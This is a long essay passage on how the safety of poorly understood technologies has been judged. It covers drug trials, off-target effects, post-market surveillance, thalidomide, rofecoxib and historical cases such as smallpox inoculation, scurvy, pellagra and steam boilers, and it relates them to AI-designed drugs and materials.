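Doctors only partly understood the drugs tested in CAST, though the trial is sometimes described as a case of a known mechanism. They knew how the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but their explanation of why suppressing them would help was wrong. That part of an explanation tends to be missing in medicine. Someone with a complete explanation would have predicted the deaths, but nobody could tell that the explanation was incomplete until the trial. Even afterwards, the researchers reported that they didn't know why the drugs had killed people.

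This counts against the idea that regulators should require explanations, because these drugs would probably have met that requirement. The choice of test also mattered, as it had for bone marrow transplants. The drugs had passed a test of suppressing extra heartbeats, and a computer search for molecules that do this best would presumably have ranked them highly. In that respect, CAST resembles the test gaming that people worry about with AI-made designs, although nobody was running a search.

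Watching the patients more closely wouldn't have helped much. Fainting, heart failure, non-fatal rhythm problems and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so there was little warning before the drugs killed a patient. The number of extra heartbeats, which doctors were tracking, had improved. Lithium's mechanism is less well understood than encainide's was, but doctors can measure the level of lithium in a patient's blood, which rises when the patient is in danger.

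An AI-designed drug with a known target can therefore have the same weakness. Zasocitinib avoids it because its trials measured clear skin, which is the benefit psoriasis patients want. The early rentosertib trial measured lung capacity, which matters to patients, but doctors will also want to know whether patients live longer, and they can't infer that from the fact that the drug blocks TNIK.

### Harms that come from somewhere else

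A listed mechanism usually describes how a drug produces its benefit, so it helps little in predicting the many side effects caused by the drug's other targets.

The antidepressant Prozac has a known target, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. More than twenty years after Prozac went on sale, *Predicting new molecular targets for known drugs* (2009) reported that it also blocks the beta-1 receptor, the one that beta blockers act on to slow the heart. The study compared 3,665 drugs with hundreds of targets by computer and predicted thousands of unexpected connections. Another team used the same approach to predict which of 73 proteins linked to side effects each of 656 approved drugs would act on, and laboratory tests confirmed many of the predictions.

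Drug companies already test new molecules against lists of proteins that a drug should not affect. But according to *The Missing Enzymes*, which analysed 3,849 research articles on drug candidates, these lists vary a great deal between companies because regulators have no clear requirement. Requiring a longer, standard list might make AI-designed drugs safer than requiring companies to explain how the drugs produce their benefits, and the rule would be easier to write.

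Santos and colleagues suggest that drugs discovered by starting from a target could be at a disadvantage on safety. Researchers who begin this way improve how well a molecule hits the chosen protein and check its effect on a few others, but they may never look properly at what it does to the rest of the cell. Santos and colleagues are speculating, but if they are right, some drugs with a known mechanism have had less scrutiny than drugs without one. Some harms also come from hitting the intended target. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart attacks, blocked the enzyme it was designed to block.

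### What a fair comparison would need

Individual cases can't show whether drugs with unknown mechanisms are more dangerous on average. Answering that would require comparing their later safety records with those of drugs whose mechanisms are known, which is difficult.

The researchers would need to classify the drugs by what was known about their mechanisms when the FDA approved them. Scientists keep working out how old drugs work, probably sooner when a drug has hurt people. If the study used today's knowledge, some drugs would count as explained because they had caused harm, and explained drugs would look less safe than they are. The researchers would also have to check the explanations, or they would misclassify drugs like benzquinamide.

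A drug's age also matters. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues estimate that at least half of all drugs date from a time when scientists tested them on whole tissues and seldom on isolated proteins. Old drugs still in use may look safe for reasons unrelated to their mechanisms, because doctors have dropped their more dangerous rivals over the decades. The study should therefore compare drugs approved in the same years and include those that companies have since withdrawn.

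A fair comparison would also have to account for the disease being treated, the number of users and doctors' experience with similar drugs. Doctors accept far more harm from a cancer drug than from a sleeping pill, and unexplained drugs are unlikely to be spread evenly across diseases. A harm that strikes one patient in 10,000 will show up among millions of users but may never appear among 5,000. The fifth drug to act on a familiar target benefits from what doctors learned by prescribing the other four, so if it turns out to be safer, that may be due to their experience rather than to its known mechanism.

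Choosing what to count as harm is also difficult. Withdrawals are easy to find, but they depend on regulators' decisions as well as on how dangerous a drug is. Suppose doctors understand why a drug damages the liver and can predict which patients are at risk. The FDA might then leave it on sale with a warning, while withdrawing an equally harmful drug whose victims nobody can predict. Having an explanation would be an advantage in this case, but it would look like a disadvantage in a study that counted only warnings.

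Finally, there may be too few unexplained drugs to show a difference in safety. Santos and colleagues found no target for 91 drugs. Suppose, for illustration, that companies withdraw 4% of explained drugs for safety reasons. We would then expect three or four withdrawals among the 91 if unexplained drugs were equally safe, and about seven if they were twice as dangerous. But even with no real difference, seven or more would occur by chance about one time in fourteen, so a doubling of the risk could easily go unproven. With only the 13 drugs on the shortest list, the study would have very little chance of detecting it.

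Serious side effects discovered after approval are much more common than withdrawals, so a study that counted them would have a better chance of finding a difference between drugs with known and unknown mechanisms. Its results would depend on how reliably doctors and regulators notice these effects.

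## Does watching a product after release catch the harms that testing missed?

*Post-market surveillance*, the collection and analysis of reports of harm after a product goes on sale, has to deal with some harms that doctors notice within weeks and others that they hardly notice at all. How quickly they notice seems to depend more on how unusual the harm looks than on how well anyone understands the product. The sleeping pill thalidomide caused a birth defect so rare that an Australian obstetrician became suspicious after three cases. The painkiller rofecoxib caused heart attacks in people old enough to have them anyway, and it stayed on sale for over five years although pharmacologists knew exactly which enzyme it blocked.

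### Why trials miss harms

If a harm affects a fraction *p* of users, the chance that nobody in a trial of *n* people suffers it is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, or roughly e to the power −*np*. This chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after a trial with no cases, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 3,000 people this gives the limit of one in 1,000 mentioned earlier. Only people who took the drug count towards *n*, so if half of the 3,000 took a placebo, the limit is one in 500. If a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000 each year, a year-long trial with 3,000 people on the drug would include no cases about three times out of four. Researchers would need 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 63,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least three, the number of cases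 that alarmed the Australian obstetrician.

The limit also holds only within the tested range, and it is much looser for a small group of patients. Suppose 2% of participants have a kidney disease that makes the drug dangerous, and the drug seriously harms one in 100 of them. A trial that gave the drug to 3,000 people would include 60 of these patients, and more often than not none of them would be seriously harmed.

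A small rise in a common illness is much harder to detect. Suppose 1% of people in an age group have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises this to 1.2%. In a year-long trial with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on placebo, we would expect 18 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Even if the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap of three or more in over half of such trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 43,000 people in each group. Yet among a million users, this drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks a year, while the drug that causes liver failure would harm 100 people.

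### Reports, signals and searches

Most surveillance starts when a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a drug caused an illness and reports it to the maker or the regulator. Thalidomide led Britain to set up its Yellow Card scheme for such reports in 1964, and the FDA long kept reports about drugs in a database called FAERS.

Regulators then look for illnesses that are reported unusually often with one drug. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug are of liver failure (3%), compared with 5,000 of the million reports about all other drugs (0.5%). The new drug's share is six times as large, which is a *signal*, meaning a reason to investigate. The study of contraceptive failures described earlier compared reports in much the same way.

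Comparing shares doesn't require doctors to report every case. If they report one case in twenty for every drug and every illness, the shares are still correct. But doctors don't report evenly. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, cite evidence that clinicians report selectively, and a review that concluded doctors seldom report hospital admissions caused by drugs. Possible reasons include forgetfulness, conflicts of interest and not knowing how to use the reporting system. A doctor is presumably more likely to report liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old than a heart attack in a 70-year-old smoker, so under-reporting is probably worst where trials are already weakest. News coverage can also distort the shares by prompting a rush of reports about one drug.

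On 11 March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year on everything from vaccines to pet food. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, which should help outsiders spot a cluster sooner. But Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the launch doesn't change what companies have to report. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system*, the reports are unverified and can't be used to calculate how often a harm occurs. Faster publication also doesn't get busy doctors to file reports, or count the people who took a drug without harm.

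The FDA's Sentinel system avoids both problems by searching health records. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own data. The FDA sends each of them the same program, and they send back totals, such as how many people filled a prescription and how many of those later went to hospital with a bleed. With 100,000 users of the heart-attack drug and 100,000 users of a rival, we would expect about 1,200 heart attacks in the first group and 1,000 in the second, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

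A 20% difference could still be misleading, because doctors don't assign drugs at random. If they tend to give the new drug to frailer patients, that alone could produce the difference. Analysts adjust for whatever the records contain, but insurance records have poor information on things like smoking. These searches also work best when someone already has a particular harm in mind.

Regulators can also order companies to do further studies. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift at the FDA over the past decade or so towards gathering evidence after approval, while many drugs reach the market on fewer and shorter trials. How much these studies add depends on their design. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies that Korean rules required, and none had a comparison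 group. In one, of a drug for a digestive disease, 40% of the patients had a medical problem during the study. Without similar patients who didn't take the drug, it is impossible to tell how many would have had one anyway.

### What surveillance has found so far

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They found that 32% had a later safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or an FDA safety communication (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Half of the drugs with an event had their first within 4.2 years of approval, according to the abstract that katheride reprints in *Hot Topics*.

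Each event in these figures is a harm that testing missed or underrated but that somebody later caught. The total leaves out any harm that nobody has noticed.

Downing's team didn't sort the drugs by whether anyone understood their mechanisms. They found that psychiatric drugs, which are often poorly understood, had events at nearly four times the rate of others. This could be evidence that unexplained drugs are riskier, but another likely reason is that in the mid-2000s the FDA put boxed warnings on whole classes of psychiatric drugs at once, such as the warning about suicidal thoughts in young people on antidepressants. A single discovery of this kind counts as an event for every new drug in the class.

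The FDA gives some cancer drugs accelerated approval, based on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, while the company gathers proof of real benefit. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 (69%) had a later safety action. That rate is higher than the one Downing's team found, but it includes ordinary new warnings on the label, which Downing's team left out. On Downing's definition, at most 12 of the 52 (23%) would qualify, though the follow-up was somewhat shorter than Downing's.

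The study suggests that looking harder for harms finds more of them. Of the 13 drugs whose makers the FDA had told to analyse safety in their follow-up study, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have asked for those analyses where it already suspected trouble, which would produce the same pattern.

Harmful drugs often stay on the market for years after the first report of harm. Onakpoya and colleagues identified 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew in at least one country between 1953 and 2013 because of harmful reactions. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the reaction was four years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was three years. Over the decades, reports have appeared sooner after launch, but this hasn't led to faster withdrawals. Only 43 of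 the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Withdrawals were rarest in Africa, where many regulators lack the staff and systems to monitor drugs.

Most of these withdrawals rested on weak evidence. In 330 cases (71%), the best evidence was case reports, and only 27 (6%) rested on a randomized trial. In another 56 (12%), the best evidence was reasoning from mechanism, a grade that seems to include withdrawals based on animal studies. Case reports are good at exposing liver damage, the most common reason for withdrawal, but nearly useless for detecting a slight rise in heart attacks. So most of the 462 withdrawn drugs probably had harms that were easy to notice. Nobody knows how many drugs with less noticeable harms are still on sale.

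### How doctors found out about thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in October 1957 and advertised it as completely safe. Mice had survived very large doses. *The History of Thalidomide* explains that the drug dissolves poorly, so little of it was getting into the animals' bodies. Nobody had measured the drug in their blood or given it to pregnant animals. When George Somers, the British distributor's chief pharmacologist, later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution, it proved highly toxic.

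The first warnings concerned nerve damage. In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss told Grünenthal about three patients with damaged nerves who had taken the drug for a year. The company replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice," although pharmacists and doctors had been reporting side effects such as cold hands and feet since April. By May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer handling the drug's application, had heard about the nerve damage and was also worried about its effects in pregnancy. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) credits her with keeping the drug off the American market despite pressure to approve it.

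Meanwhile babies were being born with hands or feet attached almost directly to the body, a defect called phocomelia. The earliest known victim was born with damaged ears on Christmas Day 1956, before the launch. The father worked for Grünenthal and had brought home samples. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a child with phocomelia and found no other case in a Bavarian institution's records going back to 1913. In September 1960 two doctors presented two more children, born on consecutive days in the same small town.

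Doctors came close several times to identifying thalidomide as the cause of the birth defects. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz asked one family about medicines and received a list of ten drugs that did not include thalidomide. In August 1961 another paediatrician, Weicker, had 20 cases, and five of the mothers had mentioned the drug. He stopped suspecting it because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely and had no such births.

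In Sydney, William McBride delivered a baby with phocomelia on 4 May 1961, another on 24 May and a third on 8 June. He had never seen a case before at his hospital, which had 4,000 births a year. If the defect normally occurs once in 100,000 births, the odds against three cases by chance among the roughly 385 births in those five weeks would be about a hundred million to one. McBride checked the mothers' notes and found that thalidomide was the only drug listed in all three. The hospital stopped using it on 13 June. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor didn't think the evidence justified the cost. The distributor's British office received McBride's concerns only on 21 November.

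By then Lenz had also linked the drug to the birth defects. In his own account, reprinted in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, he first suspected it on 11 November 1961 and telephoned Grünenthal on the 16th. The company withdrew the drug in Germany after ten days of argument and a lot of press coverage, but pharmacies in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan went on selling it for months. In *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (1962), Lenz and Knapp found the new defects in 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, while other defects had not become more common. Worldwide, the drug harmed more than 10,000 children.

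Doctors linked thalidomide to limb defects without knowing how the drug caused them, because those defects are otherwise very rare. Thalidomide also caused miscarriages, but miscarriages are common, so nobody noticed the extra ones at the time, and nobody knows how many the drug caused.

### Thalidomide's return

In 1965 a doctor reported that thalidomide relieved a painful complication of leprosy, and later trials showed that it helped against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The FDA approved it for leprosy in 1998 and for myeloma in 2006, on condition that the maker controlled who received it. A single 50 mg tablet can cause birth defects if a woman takes it between about 20 and 36 days after conception (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020, *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*). The American programme therefore checks that patients aren't pregnant, so doctors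 manage the danger, as they do with lithium, through something they can measure.

The same three researchers belong to the group that found thalidomide's target in 2010. The group attached the drug to tiny beads and mixed them with proteins from cells. One of the proteins that stuck was cereblon, which helps to choose the proteins that a cell tags for destruction. Giving zebrafish and chick embryos an altered cereblon that thalidomide couldn't bind prevented the defects. Later work showed that thalidomide and its relatives make cereblon tag proteins it would normally leave alone. In myeloma cells these include Ikaros and Aiolos, and losing them stops the cancer from growing.

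Thalidomide may damage embryos' limbs through the loss of SALL4, a protein that Donovan, An and colleagues (2018) linked to the drug in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*. People born with a faulty SALL4 gene can have limbs so similar that doctors have mistaken them for thalidomide victims, according to Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape (2018) in *Unlocking a dark past*. There are other candidates, and the question was still open in 2020. American doctors had been prescribing the drug for 12 years before anyone knew its target, and for even longer without knowing how it damages limbs.

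Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape argue that researchers should understand how a drug interacts with its target before they sell it. Their best evidence is that the two proteins involved in thalidomide's harm are slightly different in mice and rats than in humans, which is why tests in rodents could look reassuring. But researchers didn't need that explanation, which took half a century, to find an animal test that showed the harm. Somers gave the drug to pregnant rabbits and, about five months after its withdrawal, reported that their young had shortened forelegs.

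Restrictions on a drug work only as well as people follow them. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes birth defects, and in the United States women who could become pregnant must take a monthly pregnancy test and either use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex. Even so, *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports more than 4,600 pregnancies among patients in the programme between 2006 and 2017. *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* (Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari, 2023) compares 11 American programmes for such drugs and finds that their rules on contraception and testing vary a great deal, only partly because some of the drugs are more dangerous than others.

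In Brazil, where leprosy is more common, patients shared thalidomide with others. The packet carried a picture warning pregnant women not to take the drug, but some people who couldn't read the text thought the picture meant the pills were contraceptives. A new generation of children was born with the same defects.

### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999, and its mechanism was about as well explained as a drug's can be. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers. Chemists designed rofecoxib to block only COX-2.

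COX-2 also helps the body make a substance that discourages blood clots, while COX-1 in platelets makes one that encourages them. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore make clots more likely. By 1999 pharmacologists had measured a fall in the protective substance in volunteers who took such drugs, so the mechanism already gave a specific reason to suspect a risk to the heart.

In 2000 Merck published a trial in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems than those on an older painkiller, naproxen, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen. The company argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts as aspirin does, which was possible because both drugs block COX-1 in platelets. In theory, either naproxen could have protected hearts or rofecoxib could have harmed them, and without a placebo group the trial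 couldn't separate the two explanations.

Researchers gave 2,586 people either rofecoxib or a placebo to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, and found that it raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. These occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on the drug and 0.78 on placebo, and the difference became clear only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

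That is about one extra event a year for every 140 patients. A single doctor could hardly have noticed it, just as a single doctor could hardly have noticed the extra lung cancers in the beta-carotene trial. McBride's method was no use here, and only a long placebo-controlled trial settled the question.

The same could happen with rentosertib, the AI-designed pill for scarred lungs. Many people with the disease die within a few years of diagnosis, so if the drug caused a few extra deaths, doctors would probably blame the disease. An unusual infection in a young psoriasis patient on zasocitinib would be much easier to notice. Anyone planning surveillance for an unexplained drug should first identify the illnesses its users often get anyway, and rely on trials to detect whether the drug causes more of them.

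### Which products can anyone watch?

Surveillance has a good chance of working when somebody knows who has used the product, the harm stands out from ordinary illness or wear, people can stop using the product, and somebody has a duty to look for harm. Prescription drugs usually meet most of these conditions, but other products often don't.

| Artifact | Does anyone know who uses it? | Would a harm stand out? | Can use stop? | Who has to look? |
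|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drug | Pharmacies and insurers have records | Only if the illness is unusual | Within days, usually | Makers and regulators |
| Radio chip in a phone | The maker knows which models contain it | A dead phone would, faint interference might not | Often, by recall or software update | Mainly the maker |
| Cement or insulation | Rarely, once it is in a building | Rarely, because damage can take decades | Slowly and at great cost | Usually nobody |
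| Industrial process | The employer knows its workers, but nobody lists the neighbours | Only if the illness is unusual | Yes, but pollution may remain | The employer, in part |

Harms from radio chips are fairly easy to correct after release. If a phone contained an unexplained chip from a group like Princeton's, and the chip interfered with other equipment on one frequency, the phone maker could probably switch that frequency off with an update. But the owner of the other equipment might not guess the cause, and would have nowhere obvious to report the interference.

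Catching harms after release is hardest with materials. Once builders have put a new insulation into ten thousand houses, the residents may not know it is in their walls. They can't stop using it the way a patient stops taking a pill, and if it causes disease as slowly as asbestos does, most of the people exposed will have moved out by the time anyone falls ill.

Harm from chemicals in household products can also go unnoticed for years. From the 1990s, South Korean shops sold disinfectants to add to humidifier water, and the humidifiers sprayed the chemicals into the air of bedrooms. In 2011 doctors at a Seoul hospital noticed several pregnant women and new mothers with a severe, unexplained lung disease, and investigators traced it to the disinfectants. South Korea has since recognised 1,814 deaths. Like McBride, the doctors noticed an unusual illness in people who are normally healthy,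 but they did so about 17 years after the first sales, because shops keep no record of who buys a household cleaner and no one had the job of checking on the buyers.

AEMS takes reports only on products that the FDA regulates, so it wouldn't cover an AI-designed cement or factory process. American law requires chemical makers to tell the government if they learn that a substance poses a substantial risk. But that rule doesn't require them to look for risks, so a company that never looks may have nothing to report.

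## What kept technologies safe before science could explain them

Modern surveillance depends on records of who used a product, and until recently hardly anyone kept them. Yet for centuries people used dangerous things they couldn't explain. They deliberately gave healthy children smallpox, ate roots containing cyanide and worked beside steam boilers that sometimes blew up. Some of these practices became reasonably safe long before anyone understood them, but others went wrong when somebody dropped or changed a step that didn't seem to matter.

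### Smallpox in Boston

In the spring of 1721 sailors brought smallpox to Boston. The minister Cotton Mather already knew about inoculation from Onesimus, an enslaved man in his household, and from other Africans. Inoculation meant putting matter from a smallpox sore into a cut in a healthy person's skin, which usually caused a mild case and left the person immune. According to the history site Mass Moments, Mather also read reports of the method from doctors in Turkey, but the surgeon Zabdiel Boylston was the only one of Boston's medical men who would listen. Boylston started inoculating on 26 June.

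Nobody knew what caused smallpox or why it was milder when it entered through a cut, but people could still compare death rates. According to the James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox*, 844 of the 5,759 Bostonians who caught smallpox naturally died (14.7%), compared with six of the 282 whom Boylston and others inoculated (2.1%). Boylston presented his results to the Royal Society in July 1726. James Jurin found similar death rates in England, 12.9% for natural smallpox and 2.1% for inoculation.

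This falls well short of a randomized trial. The people who chose inoculation may have been healthier or richer than other Bostonians, though that could hardly explain a sevenfold difference. The figures compare people who all had smallpox, while a healthy person deciding about inoculation might never catch it. At Boston's death rates, inoculation was safer for anyone whose chance of catching smallpox was above about one in seven. That made the decision easy in 1721, when roughly half the town fell ill, but it would have been harder in a remote village.

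Counting deaths among inoculated patients missed the harm they could do by giving other people ordinary smallpox. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, a letter from 1811, recalls a shopkeeper's child whose inoculation in 1796 led to 17 other cases and eight deaths. William Douglass, a Boston doctor who opposed inoculation, blamed it for the speed of the 1721 epidemic. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox* repeats his claim that the previous outbreak, nineteen years earlier, lasted ten to twelve months and killed fewer than 400 people, with 80 deaths in the worst month. In 1721, according to Research History, 411 people died in October alone.

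Douglass's evidence is weak, since two epidemics can spread differently for many reasons. But Boylston's figures couldn't rule out his claim, because anyone who caught smallpox from an inoculated neighbour and died counted as a death from naturally caught smallpox, which made inoculation look better. A trial of a new antibiotic has the same weakness, because it doesn't count the people who later catch bacteria that have become resistant to the drug.

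### Lemons and limes

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different remedy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its ships in 1795, and scurvy soon became rare in the fleet. Nobody yet knew that the juice worked because it contained vitamin C.

Many doctors thought the acid in citrus juice cured scurvy. In *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800), Trotter reported curing scurvy with citric acid crystals and wrote that they worked as well as fresh fruit. The crystals cost less than juice and kept in any climate. But pure citric acid does nothing for scurvy, so the patients probably recovered because of something else they ate.

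If acid was the cure, limes should work as well as lemons, and doctors had long treated the two as one remedy. In *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, Gillespie wanted the navy to stock the preserved juice of either. A hospital in St Lucia had used lime juice from a Dutch ship captured in 1782, and he judged it little worse than fresh juice.

In the 1860s the British navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from colonies in the West Indies. Nobody seems to have compared the two on patients first. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues in London fed both juices to guinea pigs, which get scurvy as humans do. They found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was almost useless.

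The mistake went unnoticed for a while because steamships had shortened voyages, and few sailors other than polar explorers now went without fresh food long enough to need the juice. The crews of a British Arctic expedition took lime juice daily through the winter of 1875 to 1876, but still fell ill within weeks of setting out on sledge journeys without it.

When a treatment failed, doctors could blame something else. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* describes a polar crew of 28, six of whom had scurvy. The two worst cases received lime juice, but only one improved quickly. The report suggests that worry about his family and fear of the local people held the other man back. Meanwhile, researchers had proposed quite different causes. Anderson's *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy* recounts that in 1847 one doctor credited the casein in milk with curing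 the disease. *Items*, a medical notice from 1868, reported that injecting frogs with salt water produced patches like those of scurvy, which seemed to support an old theory that salt meat was to blame.

*The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) called it "an article of medical faith" that scurvy came from a lack of vegetable food and that remedies like lime juice had nearly ended it. Yet the planners of Robert Falcon Scott's 1901 Antarctic expedition paid scurvy far more attention than frostbite or hypothermia, according to *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*. The expedition's doctor blamed scurvy on tainted tinned meat, and several of the men developed it.

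Chick settled the question with guinea pigs more than a decade before chemists identified vitamin C. The navy could have made a similar comparison in the 1860s by giving the two juices to different groups of sailors with scurvy. It had no good theory of what made the juice work, so it could not tell by reasoning alone whether a substitute would work too. Likewise, when the maker of an unexplained drug or material changes a supplier or an ingredient, the change may be harmless, but only a new test can show that.

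### Maize and cassava

People in Mexico and Central America have cooked maize with wood ash or mineral lime for thousands of years. This loosens the hulls and makes a dough that holds together, which is probably the reason most cooks would have given for it. It also releases niacin, a vitamin that maize contains in a form people can't digest. *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites a study in which alkaline treatment released between 8% and 65% of the niacin.

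Europeans brought maize home without the cooking method. They had mills that could grind it dry, so softening the hulls first may well have seemed unnecessary. In 1735, according to *Pellagrous encephalopathy presenting as alcohol withdrawal delirium*, a Spanish doctor described pellagra, a disease of poor people who lived largely on maize. It inflames the skin, causes diarrhoea and confusion, and can kill. According to *Pellagra* (1909), Italy had 22 special hospitals for the disease by then, and it had been established in South Carolina for at least 18 years.

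Many doctors suspected a poison in the maize, but by 1915 Joseph Goldberger, an American public health doctor, had shown that the diet was missing something. *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* recounts that it took two more decades to identify the missing substance, niacin. The body can also make niacin from tryptophan, a component of protein, as *Tryptophan Metabolism* explains, but maize is short of that too. People who ate enough meat, milk or beans with their maize stayed well. If an eighteenth-century government had tested maize on healthy, well-fed volunteers for a few weeks, the crop would have passed.

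Knowing the cause of pellagra eventually allowed American companies to add niacin to flour and cereals, a fix that nobody could have found by copying tradition. It nearly eradicated the disease in the United States. But curing patients doesn't help much if their food stays the same. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* gives a first-hand account of a hospital in southwest Tanzania in the late 1970s, where vitamin injections that cost pennies cured patients within days. The same people came back a year later, at the end of the dry season, when stored maize was all they had left to eat.

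Bitter varieties of cassava, a South American root, release cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples remove it by grating, washing and draining the root, then leaving it for days before baking. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa, but they didn't always bring the full procedure. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate poisoning, but it can leave enough cyanide to do damage over weeks. In 1981 more than 1,000 people in Mozambique developed konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs, after a drought left them with little to eat but bitter cassava and they shortened the processing.

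Copying the whole procedure would have prevented both diseases without any knowledge of chemistry. But this rule is hard to keep, because it requires laborious work every day for no visible reason, and nothing bad happens on the first day someone skips it.

### Steam boilers

Boiler explosions, unlike pellagra, left no doubt about what had caused the deaths. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat explosions killed some 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848. The engineers who ran the boilers had sometimes trained for only three months. They knew that explosions tended to follow low water, but not why. One popular theory was that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded.

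In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. From 1831 to 1836 its researchers ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry, and ruled out the hydrogen theory. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings, since the Institute published the report in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. The findings circulated more widely in 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

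In 1838, after a steamboat boiler explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) notes that people disagreed about why boilers exploded. The act required an inspection every six months but specified no test. The inspector gave an opinion on whether the boiler was sound and collected five dollars from the boat's owner. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect on explosions.

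In 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a stricter act. Every year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the level allowed in service, for example 165 pounds per square inch for a boiler that would run at 110. Cold water hardly expands when the pressure drops, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. Inspectors could also put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. They could do all this without a theory of why boilers exploded. Langlois and colleagues think the pressure test was probably the main reason the law worked.

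Their annual figures average about 43 explosions per billion person-miles for 1825 to 1832, 9 for 1845 to 1852, and 2.3 for 1853 to 1860. So most of the improvement came before the 1852 act. Mechanics had made many small changes, and one of the most useful was a pump that kept feeding the boiler while a boat was stopped. Earlier pumps ran off the main shaft, so they stopped at the dock while the fires kept burning, and most explosions happened at docks. The researchers project that the rate would have averaged about 6.4 for 1853 to 1860 if the earlier trend had continued. The act probably explains much of the gap between 6.4 and 2.3, although the pumps and better gauges were spreading in the same years.

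Inspectors could also get things wrong. The Treasury introduced the Evans safety guard after the act, and it became so controversial that *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats it as a failure of scientific technology.

The act covered passenger steamboats, and much of the pressure to inspect boilers on land came from private organisations. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, quotes a report of a bobbin factory's boiler that burst beside a school and killed eight children. In 1854, according to the Science Museum Group, British engineers set up the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which inspected its subscribers' boilers. According to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days in the 1850s, and factory owners assumed they would lose a boiler and a worker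 or two.

The Hartford company, founded in 1866, sold boiler inspection and insurance together. An insurer pays when a boiler bursts, so it has a reason to find weak boilers first. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reports that claims fell relative to premiums when insurers inspected properly, and that cutting spending on inspection risked raising claims by much more than it saved. In 1915 inspectors found 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale, which any trained person can recognise without knowing the physics of steam.

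Boiler insurance reached only the owners who bought it. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880, the year ASME was founded. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. ASME started work on a boiler design code in 1911 and published it in 1915, in 114 small pages. By 2001 the code ran to over 16,000 pages, and 49 states had adopted parts of it as law.

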